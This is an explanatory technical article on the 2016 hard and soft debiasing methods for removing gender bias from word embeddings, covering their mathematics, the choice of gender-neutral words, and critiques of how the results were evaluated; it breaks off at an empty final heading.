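# Hard and soft debiasing of word embeddings: the 2016 method of Bolukbasi, Chang, Zou, Saligrama and Kalai

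## What counts as gender bias in a word embedding, and which words should be free of it?

Hard debiasing and soft debiasing are two procedures for editing a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers (a vector) learned from which words occur near each other in text. Embeddings pick up stereotypes along with meanings. In one widely used embedding, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". The two procedures aim to remove this gender association from words like "nurse" but keep it in words like "queen", which are female by definition. Tolga Bolukbasi, Kai-Wei Chang, James Zou, Venkatesh Saligrama and Adam Kalai, who worked at Boston University and Microsoft Research, introduced both procedures in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016).

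Removing gender bias from a word embedding requires deciding what counts as bias and which words should be free of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined bias geometrically. They chose the words that should be free of it partly by hand and partly with a classifier, and that choice is more debatable than the definition.

### Words as vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied an embedding made with word2vec. This tool trains a small neural network to predict a word from the words around it, or the other way round, and uses the network's internal weights as the word vectors. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) point out in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, that such a vector reflects how people used a word, including their opinions and prejudices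 as well as the word's meaning.

Researchers usually rescale every vector to length one. They then measure the similarity of two words by the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Because the vectors have length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

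Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adding the vector for "woman" and finding the nearest word, which is "queen". When "computer programmer" replaces "king", the same arithmetic gives "homemaker", which is where the paper's title comes from.

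That example is weaker evidence than it looks. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) stress in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard programs never return a word from the question, so "computer programmer" was not available as an answer. When they removed this restriction, "computer programmer" was the nearest word. The restriction does have a purpose unrelated to sexism. Without it, the standard method's accuracy on ordinary analogy questions fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". That "homemaker" is the closest of the other words is still a fact about the embedding, but one hand-picked analogy is weak evidence.

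The embedding in question, w2vNEWS for short, has 300 numbers per word and covers 3 million English words and phrases from Google News. For their main tests the authors started from the 50,000 most frequent terms and threw out everything with capitals, digits or punctuation and everything of 20 characters or more, which left 26,377. (The term "computer programmer" is not among them. Nissim and colleagues found it at rank 57,255.)

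### Evidence of stereotype

Counting which words occur together would be a poor way to find stereotypes, because writers tend not to mention gender when it is the expected one. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", so a naive count would associate nursing with men. In the w2vNEWS embedding, however, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore measured how far along the line from "he" to "she" each occupation word falls in the embedding (its projection). Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian fell at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher at the "he" end. They then asked ten US-based crowd workers whether each occupation is stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between the projections and the ratings, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when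 they agree exactly, was 0.51. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this strong, but "moderate" seems fairer because the two rankings clearly go together but with plenty of exceptions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projection in an embedding trained on web text with a different algorithm, GloVe. The two embeddings' rankings of occupations had a correlation of 0.81. This is much higher than the correlation between w2vNEWS and the crowd's ratings, so the gender lean is unlikely to be specific to news writing or word2vec. It also suggests that the embeddings share some gender associations that people would not call stereotypes.

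A further test let a program propose the analogies, which removes the suspicion of hand-picking. It looked for pairs of words x and y whose difference points the same way as the difference between "she" and "he", using the score

$$S(x,y)=\cos(\vec{she}-\vec{he},\ \vec{x}-\vec{y})\quad\text{if } \|\vec{x}-\vec{y}\|\le 1,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. At least half of the ten workers judged 72 of the 150 best-scoring pairs to be appropriate (queen and king, sister and brother) and 29 to reflect a gender stereotype (sewing and carpentry, nurse and surgeon). Nissim and colleagues' objection partly applies here too, because x and y can never be the same word, so "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" can't appear on the list.

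Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the harm with a hypothetical case. Suppose a search engine uses an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science students, and two pages differ only in the names Mary and John. If computer science terms lie closer to male names in the embedding, the search engine ranks John's page higher.

### What to remove and what to keep

One response is to remove gender from the embedding altogether. Ben Schmidt tried this in *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015), using an embedding made from about 14 million student reviews of teachers on RateMyProfessors. His method, "vector rejection", subtracts from every word's vector the part that lies along the line from "he" to "she", then does the same for "man" and "woman". Afterwards the nearest word to "she" was "he". "Guy" rose from 1,826th place among the neighbours of "she" to about sixth, and "bubbly" and "ditzy"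 fell out of the top twenty. Schmidt wanted to see how the network of meanings would look without patterns that map onto gender, and treating every word alike makes sense for that purpose.

For a search engine or a translation program it makes less sense, because "she" and "he" do differ in gender and the program needs to know it. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who describe Schmidt's approach as similar to theirs but simpler, wanted to be selective. They set four goals:

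1. A gender-neutral word such as "nurse" should be equally far from both members of a pair such as "he" and "she".
2. Gender associations among the neutral words themselves should shrink.
3. Neutral words should keep their other associations, even inside stereotyped groups, so that fashion words stay near fashion words and football words near football words.
4. Associations that hold by definition, such as the one between "man" and "father", should stay.

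The first goal calls for a measure of *direct bias*, a neutral word's component along the gender direction. Write *g* for that direction, a vector of length one. The authors compute it from ten word pairs, but one can read it simply as "from he to she". Let *N* be the set of gender-neutral words, with vectors $w_1$ to $w_n$. Since every vector has length one, the cosine of the angle between a word and *g* is simply their inner product, and the direct bias of an embedding is the average

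$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{|w_1\cdot g|^c+|w_2\cdot g|^c+\dots+|w_n\cdot g|^c}{n}.$$

The absolute value stops female-leaning and male-leaning words from cancelling each other out. The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 1, a word counts in proportion to its lean. At *c* = 0, any lean, however slight, counts in full, which might suit a use such as college admissions, where even a small preference by gender is unacceptable.

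For 327 occupations in w2vNEWS, with *c* = 1, the direct bias was 0.08. Responsibly, an independent software library that reimplements the method, gives 0.073 for the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi et al. take their figure as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. Real word vectors aren't random, so this is only a rough baseline, but 0.08 is modest by comparison. The order of the occupations, with nurses at one end and captains at the other, is better evidence of a gender component than the average.

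Researchers still use this definition, although a low direct bias is known to rule out little more than a lean along *g*. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, computed direct bias for three kinds of embedding, along with scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words lie to two sets of attribute words. Removing a single direction brought direct bias close to zero in all three, but the WEAT scores changed more slowly and less consistently.

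Bolukbasi et al. use the term *indirect bias* for similarity between two neutral words that comes from the gender associations they share. Even if one deleted every gendered word from the embedding, "receptionist" would still lie closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. The difficulty is that shared gender associations are rarely the only reason two words are similar. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but their related meanings would place them close together anyway.

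Their measure, β, asks how much of a similarity disappears along with the gender component. Take a word's vector *w*, subtract the part that lies along *g*, and write $w_\perp = w-(w\cdot g)\,g$ for what is left. Do the same for the other word, *v*. Then

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}.$$

β is the share of the original similarity that is lost when the gender component is removed from both vectors and they are rescaled to length one. For "receptionist" and "softball" β is 67%, so a third of their similarity remains. It is 35% for "waitress" and "softball", and 42% for "maestro" and "football". For "pitcher" and "softball" it is −1%, as one would hope, since pitchers play softball.

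These percentages need care because β is a ratio that swings widely when the original similarity is small, and the authors don't list the original similarities. β also removes only *g*, so it doesn't capture gender associations in other directions. The authors admit that there is no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is due to gender.

### Choosing the neutral words

Both the goals and the measure of direct bias depend on the set *N*. In a workshop paper from earlier the same year, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for the biased words directly. They asked crowd workers for words likely to reflect a gender stereotype, collected 438, used 350 of them to fit a correction and kept 88 to test it. For the main paper, they instead listed the gender-specific words, which are much rarer than neutral ones, and treated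 all other words as neutral, so the correction applies to every word not on the list.

To build the list, they looked up each of the 26,377 words in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, and took the most frequent sense where a word had several. A word became a candidate if its definition contained any of fourteen terms, in the singular or plural: female, male, woman, man, girl, boy, sister, brother, daughter, son, grandmother, grandfather, wife, husband. This produced hundreds of candidates, some of them irrelevant. The definition of "mating", for example, contains both "male" and "female", but mating is specific to neither. They then went through the candidates by hand with web search in mind, and treated a word as neutral whenever they were in doubt. They counted all clothing words as neutral, even "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment, reasoning that people of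 every gender wear any given type of clothing. This left 218 gender-specific words.

Most words on the list are unsurprising, such as "he", "she", "stepdaughter" and "businesswoman". Others are hard to defend, including "deer", "viagra", "feminism", "barbershop" and "dowry". The authors also applied their strict rule inconsistently. They give "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as words with exceptions, since some women have beards, men have a little estrogen and some Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis, yet the list includes "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi". "Feminism" is probably the entry that matters most. Eight of ten crowd workers judged the generated analogy between feminism and conservatism to be a stereotype, but "feminism" is exempt from correction because it is on the list. Later research has reused some of these entries. The gendered words in *The Geometry of Distributed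 Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) include "viagra", "strongman" and "monastery".

The list of 218 gender-specific words covers only the 26,377 terms used in the main tests. To extend it to all 3 million terms in the vocabulary, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on the 26,377 labelled terms. This classifier treats each word as a point in 300-dimensional space and looks for a flat boundary between the gender-specific and neutral words, with as wide a gap as possible between the boundary and the nearest points. It then labels a new word according to which side of the boundary the word falls on. They ran the classifier on the rest of the vocabulary and added the words it marked as gender-specific to the original 218, which brought the full list to 6,449.

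Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the classifier by splitting the labelled words into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this for each part in turn. They report an F-score of 0.627 (plus or minus 0.102) and a balanced accuracy of 95.12% (plus or minus 1.46), which seem to contradict each other. The F-score combines precision, the share of words marked as gendered that are gendered, with recall, the share of gendered words that the classifier finds. Balanced accuracy gives the gendered and neutral words equal weight, however many words each group contains.

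Balanced accuracy and F-score can differ widely here because gendered words are rare, about one in 121. A classifier that is right about 95% of the words in each class has a balanced accuracy of 95%. It finds 207 of the 218 gendered words, but it also mislabels about 1,300 of the 26,159 neutral ones. Only about one in seven of the words it marks is then gendered, and its F-score is about 0.24. (Plain accuracy is uninformative, since a program that called every word neutral would be right more than 99% of the time.) The two reported figures also come from different classifiers. For the balanced test, Bolukbasi and colleagues reweighted the examples and tuned a setting that they otherwise left at its default. The default classifier produced the list of 6,449 words, so the F-score is the figure that applies to that list. If precision and recall were about equal, this classifier would be wrong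 about more than a third of the words it marked and would miss more than a third of those it should find.

Even that figure describes only the frequent, lower-case words on which Bolukbasi and colleagues could check the labels. Most of the 3 million terms are rarer, and many are names or capitalised phrases, which were absent from the classifier's training data. In *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?'*, a student project at Carleton College, Ellis, Polanco and colleagues repeated the step and got 6,399 words, 88% of which were also on the original list. Both lists of gender-specific terms contained nonsense, such as "Senate Permanent Subcommittee" in the original and "guh" in the students' version.

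The code that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released comes with the 218 seeds and another list, a "full" one of 1,441 words. Their example command passes the number 50,000 to the list-building program, so this shorter list probably covers only the most frequent part of the vocabulary.

Dwyer and colleagues object that debiasing assumes the vectors are biased, so a classifier that uses those same vectors can't fairly decide which words should keep their gender associations. They ask what should happen to "beard", or to the name "Alex".

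Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that the choice of words is subjective and that users should ideally adapt it to their application. Others have returned to listing the neutral words directly. For *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019), two annotators reviewed the 3,000 most frequent English words and agreed that 1,031 were gender-neutral. With such a list, no word counts as neutral by default, but the list covers a tiny part of a vocabulary of 3 million.

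## How do hard and soft debiasing change the word vectors?

Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard and soft debiasing both use a list of neutral words and a gender direction, *g*, but they change the vectors differently. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of each neutral word to zero, then makes the vectors in gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for opposite gender components. Soft debiasing applies one linear transformation to every word, neutral or not, that balances reducing gender components against preserving the similarities between words.

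### The gender direction

In their workshop paper of June 2016, Bolukbasi and his colleagues used the difference between "she" and "he" as *g*. But the words in a single pair differ in more than gender. "Man" is also an exclamation ("oh man!"), a verb ("man the station") and a word for people in general, so the difference between "woman" and "man" reflects those uses as well. Different pairs also carry different stereotypes, and chance variation in the word counts adds noise. Using several pairs makes it easier to separate the gender difference they share from the peculiarities of each one. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, the machine learning conference that accepted the main paper, suggested averaging over several pairs to get more robust results, and the published version uses ten.

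Bolukbasi et al. tested each female-male word pair on two lists of words from crowd workers. One list had words that are gendered by definition, like "waitress" and "menswear", and the other had words that carry a stereotype, like "sewing" and "football". They kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions from each list. A pair classifies a word correctly if the word lies closer to the pair's member of the matching gender.

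| Pair | Right on definitional words | Right on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

Most gendered word pairs predict gender stereotypes almost as well as they predict which words are gendered by definition, and "Mary" and "John" predict stereotypes better than definitions. So the direction that separates "waitress" from "waiter" also separates "sewing" from "football". Removing that direction from neutral words should therefore reduce stereotypes, but removing it from every word would also damage the distinction between words like "waitress" and "waiter".

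To extract the shared direction, the authors use principal component analysis (PCA), which takes a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they spread out most, the top principal component. They first centre each pair, which means subtracting the average of its two vectors from both. For a pair $x_i, y_i$ this leaves two opposite vectors, $(x_i-y_i)/2$ and $-(x_i-y_i)/2$. PCA on the resulting 20 vectors gives the unit vector *g* that maximises

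$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g\cdot(x_i-y_i)\big)^2 .$$

The vector *g* points in the direction along which the ten differences have the largest total squared length. The order of the words within a pair doesn't matter, because the differences are squared.

The centring is easy to get wrong. The main paper's prose describes taking the principal components of the ten difference vectors, but its formula centres each pair instead. Ordinary PCA software first subtracts the mean of its input vectors. If the inputs are the ten differences, their mean is largely the gender signal, so subtracting it removes that signal. Suppose there were only two pairs, with differences (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). Their mean is (1, 0), the direction they share. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3), whose top component is (0, 1), at right angles to the correct direction.

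Centring each pair avoids this. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) proved in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* that the centred vectors already sum to zero, so subtracting their mean changes nothing. A comment in the source code of Responsibly, the independent reimplementation, calls the 2016 paper's description a mistake and cites Bolukbasi and colleagues' own code. Both Responsibly and WEFE, another library for studying bias in embeddings, centre each pair. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, avoid the problem by stacking the differences in a matrix and taking its top singular vector without subtracting any mean, which gives the same direction for the same pairs.

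Bolukbasi and colleagues report that in w2vNEWS the top component, *g*, explains most of the variance in the ten pair differences, far more than any other component. When they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with ten random vectors, the variance was spread much more evenly. Kresin and colleagues report about 48% for the top component and nearly 80% for the top five. They say they assume that the differences average to zero, which can't be true if the pairs share a gender direction, but their formula doesn't subtract a mean, so the assumption doesn't affect the result. Responsibly stops with an error when the top component's share is below half, so 48% would just fail its check. By either account, a good part of the difference between the female and male words lies outside *g*.

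### Hard debiasing

The *neutralize* step takes each neutral word *w*, subtracts its gender component and rescales the result to length one:

$$w \;:=\; \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

Removing the gender component changes most word vectors only slightly. The vector for an occupation with a gender component of 0.08, the average for occupations in w2vNEWS, keeps 99.7% of its length before rescaling and turns by less than five degrees.

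The *equalize* step works on pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let μ be the average of the two vectors, and let $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$ be the part of that average outside the gender direction. Write $e_g=(e\cdot g)\,g$ for the gender part of a word *e*, and $\mu_g$ for the gender part of the average. Each of the two words becomes

$$e \;:=\; \nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{e_g-\mu_g}{\|e_g-\mu_g\|}.$$

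Both words now have the same non-gender part, ν. The fraction is *g* for one word and −*g* for the other, so their gender parts are equal and opposite. The square root gives each vector a length of one, because ν is at right angles to *g* and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to $\|\nu\|^2+(1-\|\nu\|^2)=1$.

To illustrate both steps, suppose each word vector has three numbers and *g* = (1, 0, 0), so the first number is the gender component.

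| Stage | nurse | grandmother | grandfather | nurse and grandmother | nurse and grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (−0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Neutralized | (0, 1, 0) | unchanged | unchanged | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Equalized | (0, 1, 0) | (0.526, 0.56, 0.64) | (−0.526, 0.56, 0.64) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The last two columns give similarities. Neutralizing narrows the gap between them but doesn't close it, because "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in their second and third numbers, and "nurse" has a large second number. Equalizing the pair starts with its average, (0.12, 0.56, 0.64), and drops the gender component to get ν = (0, 0.56, 0.64). The squared length of ν is 0.7232. Each equalized vector has length 1, so its squared gender component is 0.2768, and the component's magnitude is 0.526.

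After hard debiasing, every neutral word is equally similar to both words of every equalized pair. Equalizing makes the difference between the two words of a pair, $e_1-e_2$, a multiple of *g*, and neutralizing gives each neutral word *w* a dot product of zero with *g*. Therefore $w\cdot(e_1-e_2)=0$, which means $w\cdot e_1=w\cdot e_2$. The neutral word is also equally far from both, because the squared distance between two vectors *w* and *e* of length one is $2-2\,w\cdot e$.

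Centring the gender components, rather than only rescaling them, keeps "male" and "female" distinct. In w2vNEWS both words lie on the female side of zero, with "female" further out. Bolukbasi et al. speculate that phrases like "male nurse" are responsible. Rescaling alone would give both words the same vector, and the analogy "father is to male as mother is to female" would be lost. Centring puts them on opposite sides of zero.

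Equalizing also makes the gendered words more gendered, a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Any length that the two words lose outside the gender direction goes into the gender component. In the example, the gap between "grandmother" and "grandfather" along *g* grows from 0.96 to 1.05. Algebra shows that the step can never narrow this gap. If half of a pair's squared difference lies along *g*, which is about the share that Kresin and colleagues found, the gap grows by a factor of at least 1.4.

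The guarantee covers only the pairs on the list. The data that Bolukbasi and colleagues released include a file of crowdsourced female and male pairs to equalize, separate from the ten defining pairs. The Responsibly library equalizes both lists. In a code comment, a developer of the library asks whether its formula agrees with the original code, which adds a multiple of *g* directly. The two should agree for pairs, because the fraction in the formula is then always plus or minus *g*. With a set of three words and a single direction, at least two words would receive the same vector, so larger sets need a subspace with more directions.

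Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of equalizing with the word "babysit". Before debiasing, it is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by a wider margin than for other gendered pairs. Removing *g* from "babysit" can't fully correct this, but equalizing can, and "babysit" should still end up closer to the grandparents than to "gal" and "guy". Their example of a drawback is "grandfather", which has a meaning that "grandmother" lacks. A language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but equalizing removes the distinction.

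One could avoid equalizing by removing more directions. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that removing every direction in which the chosen pairs differ, not just the top one, makes a word equally similar to both members of each pair without changing the pairs. With ten pairs, this can mean removing ten directions. Kresin and colleagues found that each additional direction removed moves the words further from their original positions, and that words overall keep fewer of their nearest neighbours. Equalizing limits that damage to the listed pairs, which seems better when the list is short. The 2019 paper also advises against rescaling vectors to length one before debiasing, as Bolukbasi and colleagues do, because its theoretical guarantee depends on the original lengths.

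### Soft debiasing

Soft debiasing is for users who don't want to lose distinctions like the one about regulations. Write *W* for the matrix whose columns are all the word vectors and *N* for the matrix of the neutral ones. The method looks for a 300-by-300 matrix *T* that minimises

$$\|(TW)^\top(TW)-W^\top W\|_F^2\;+\;\lambda\,\|(TN)^\top(Tg)\|_F^2 .$$

The symbol ⊤ marks a transposed matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. $W^\top W$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of words, so the first term penalises any change to them. The second term penalises any similarity that remains between the transformed neutral words and the transformed gender direction. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. At the end they rescale each transformed vector to length one.

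The problem is awkward in this form because *T* appears several times in each product. The authors substitute $X=T^\top T$, which turns the objective into

$$\|W^\top XW-W^\top W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|N^\top Xg\|_F^2,$$

under the condition that *X* is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top Xv$ is never negative for any vector *v*. This is a semidefinite program, a type of problem in which any local minimum is also the global one. From the best *X* one can recover a suitable *T* by taking a matrix square root.

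Size is the remaining obstacle. With 400,000 words, the table of similarities has 160 billion entries. The authors therefore apply a singular value decomposition, which writes *W* as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where *U* and *V* have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is diagonal. Multiplying by *V* leaves sums of squares unchanged, so *V* drops out:

$$\|W^\top(X-I)W\|_F^2=\|\Sigma U^\top(X-I)U\Sigma\|_F^2 .$$

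The matrix on the right is only 300 by 300. The equation is exact as long as one keeps all 300 singular values, although Rakshit, Singh and colleagues (2024) say in *From Prejudice to Parity* that the decomposition loses information.

The objective comes from the workshop paper, where Bolukbasi and colleagues used the difference between "he" and "she" as the only direction and their 350 crowd-suggested training words instead of the full set of neutral words. On the 88 test words, the variance along the he–she line fell from 0.02 to 0.001. For a random sample of other words, it barely changed, from 0.005 to 0.0055. The transformation thus reduced the gender component of stereotyped words outside the training set and left other words roughly as they were, which is impressive for so few training words. Scores on four standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.003.

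The version submitted to NIPS seems to have built on this. Its reviewers describe a linear transformation followed by "surgery" on the gendered words, and one found the surgery section unreadable. The published paper presents hard and soft debiasing as alternatives.

### What the soft objective does to "he" and "she"

The published version differs from the workshop one in a way that matters. Its penalty on gender covers all the neutral words, which make up 99% of the vocabulary, so the transformation has little room to treat neutral and gendered words differently. Neither paper works out the consequences, but one can do so by hand in a simplified case. Suppose that *T* may change only the gender component, so that $X=I-\alpha\,gg^\top$ for some α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the gender component disappears. Let *m* be the sum of the squared gender components of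 all words, and *k* the same sum for the neutral words. The objective becomes

$$\alpha^2m^2+\lambda(1-\alpha)^2k,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda k}{m^2+\lambda k}.$$

The transformation then multiplies the gender component of every word by $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, before the final rescaling. That includes "he", "she", "queen" and "father". It can't shrink the lean of "nurse" without shrinking that of "queen" in the same proportion. (This simplified case doesn't describe the workshop version, in which the other words kept their gender components.)

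As λ grows, α approaches 1 and every word loses its gender component. Soft debiasing with a large λ therefore matches hard debiasing only for the neutral words, although the main paper says it "corresponds exactly". Hard debiasing keeps the gender component of gendered words and enlarges it for equalized pairs. The mismatch would occur even without the simplification, because for a very large λ the transformed gender direction must be at right angles to every transformed neutral word. The more than 26,000 neutral words almost certainly span all 300 dimensions, in which case the only solution is *Tg* = 0, which erases *g* from the whole vocabulary. Dev and Phillips do this on purpose in their method, which projects *g* out of all words.

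In the three-number example, removing the gender component from all three word vectors and rescaling them gives "nurse" a similarity of 0.80 to "grandmother" and 0.51 to "grandfather". "Nurse" stays closer to "grandmother" because this procedure doesn't equalize the pair "grandmother" and "grandfather". Hard debiasing does, so both similarities are 0.56.

The setting λ = 0.2 is puzzling too. If the typical squared gender component is about 0.005, the workshop paper's figure for ordinary words, then *m* and *k* are both around 130 for the 26,377 words of the main tests. The formula then gives α ≈ 0.0015, and each gender component shrinks by less than 0.1%. A less restricted *T* could remove somewhat more, but probably not enough to matter. Yet the soft-debiased embedding scored slightly differently from the original on standard tests, and a change this small could hardly have caused that.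 Bolukbasi et al. probably scaled the two parts of the objective in some way they didn't report. If they had used averages instead of sums, for example, the same λ would give α ≈ 0.98 and remove about 84% of each gender component.

The 2016 paper's repository describes scripts and a ready-made embedding for hard debiasing only. The Responsibly library accepts "soft" as a setting but has no code for it, so it returns the embedding without any debiasing. Rakshit and colleagues print the steps of a soft debiasing algorithm, but theirs adds up the norms without squaring them, which is a different objective, and they don't specify the weights. Anyone reproducing the 2016 soft-debiased embedding would have to try several scalings and see which one matches the published scores.

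## Did the method remove gender bias and keep the embedding useful?

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested for bias by repeating their analogy test with crowd workers, and for usefulness by running three standard benchmarks. Hard debiasing did well on both. But they didn't look closely at the similarities between neutral words in either test, and later researchers found that most of the gender information remained after debiasing.

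### The crowd test

For each edited embedding, a program again generated 150 word pairs, and ten crowd workers judged each pair. After hard debiasing, the share of pairs that a majority called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes, but the paper gives this result only as a chart.

Bolukbasi et al. count five of ten votes as a majority, but the votes in their appendix give the reported shares of 19% before debiasing and 6% after only if a majority requires at least six. With a threshold of five, the shares are 25% and 9%. The drop is roughly threefold either way.

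Much of this drop was inevitable. The test scores a pair *x*, *y* by the cosine between *x* − *y* and "she" − "he". After hard debiasing, "she" and "he" differ only along the gender direction *g*, and neutral words have no component along *g*, so every pair of neutral words scores zero. "Nurse" and "surgeon", for example, can't appear on the new list, whatever other associations they keep. Each of the 150 pairs in the appendix contains at least one of the 218 gender-specific words.

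The appendix also allows a fairer comparison. Before debiasing, 24 of the 29 stereotyped pairs consisted of two neutral words, and the arithmetic ruled all of those out. The other five contained a gender-specific word. After debiasing, there were nine stereotyped pairs with a gender-specific word, including hostess and bartender (eight votes), ballerina and dancer (seven), and maid and housekeeper (six). Some increase was expected, since pairs with a gender-specific word now filled all 150 places. But hard debiasing doesn't neutralize the words on its gender-specific list, so it can't remove a stereotype that "hostess" or "ballerina" carries.

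The number of appropriate pairs stayed steady, which is a good result, though the votes call for slight caution. Most of these pairs are obvious, like mother and father, but eight of the ten workers also accepted the pair "suitor" and "takeover bid".

### From "nurse" to "physician"

The paper highlights the puzzle "he is to doctor as she is to what?" The original embedding returned "nurse", and the hard-debiased one returned "physician". Nissim and colleagues' objection to the "computer programmer" analogy also applies here, because the standard solver is not allowed to return a word from the question. When they lifted that rule, the original embedding returned "doctor", so the change from "nurse" to "physician" is a change in the second-ranked answer.

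After debiasing, the answer also follows almost automatically. The solver looks for the word closest to "doctor" + "she" − "he". For a neutral word, "she" − "he" adds nothing to the score, so the solver ranks neutral words by their similarity to "doctor" alone. It therefore returns a near-synonym, and would return the same one if "he" and "she" were swapped. This confirms that neutral words are now equally close to "he" and "she", which the algebra already guarantees.

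Nissim and colleagues also showed how much such answers depend on settings. They used the 2016 scoring formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to", and varied the size of the vocabulary and the greatest distance allowed between the two words of a pair:

| Vocabulary | Distance limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.0 (the 2016 settings) | midwife |
| 25,000 | 1.0 | nurse |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | gynecologist |
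| 50,000 | 0.8 | doctors |

"Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent term, so it narrowly missed the 2016 cutoff. It also isn't clearly a stereotype, because it may reflect who the patients are. When the input words are allowed as answers, the same embedding completes "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian".

Another problem is that researchers choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias in which the researchers accidentally reversed their analogy question and still found a biased-looking answer to publish. Nissim's team accepts that embeddings contain human biases but doubts that analogies are a good way to measure them. *Word Embedding Bias*, the documentation for the responsibly library, which reimplements the 2016 method, warns that the ban on repeated words may force "fake" biased analogies. The library has a setting that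 checks for this.

### The benchmarks

Two of the three benchmarks compare the embedding with human judgements of word pairs. RG has 65 pairs of nouns. According to *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013), 51 college students rated how similar the nouns in each pair were in meaning, from 0 to 4. WS has 353 pairs, rated from 0 to 10. *SimLex-999* (2014) points out that the WS raters judged association, not similarity. For both benchmarks, the score is the Spearman correlation between the human ratings and the cosines between the two words' vectors.

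The third benchmark comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. It has 8,000 analogy questions about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", and the score is the percentage of right answers. For the reduced vocabulary of 26,377 words, Bolukbasi and colleagues report these scores, with correlations multiplied by 100:

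| Benchmark | Original | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

All the scores are higher with the full vocabulary, but the pattern is the same. RG rose from 76.1 to 76.5 after hard debiasing and 76.9 after soft debiasing. WS started at 70.0 and fell by at most 0.3, and the analogy score stayed at 71.2 throughout.

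Neither method noticeably damaged the embedding by these measures, but Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) give several reasons to be cautious about word similarity tests in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*. Raters confuse similarity with relatedness, so "cup" and "coffee" score higher in WS than "car" and "train". Researchers seldom check whether small differences are statistically significant. Good scores on word similarity also don't reliably correspond to good results in parsing, text classification or sentiment analysis.

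The 8,000 analogy questions cover forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs, and none concerns gender, so an embedding stripped of gender altogether would probably score about as well. The benchmarks therefore don't test whether "queen" is still female, which was one of the method's four goals, and only the crowd test gives evidence on that.

Debiasing can also have uneven effects that average scores don't show. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, Sugino and Itoh (2025) debiased Japanese word vectors trained on Wikipedia. For each edited vector, they found the nearest original word and checked whether a classifier still put that word in the same news category. The effect of debiasing differed greatly among the five categories.

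### Why so little changed

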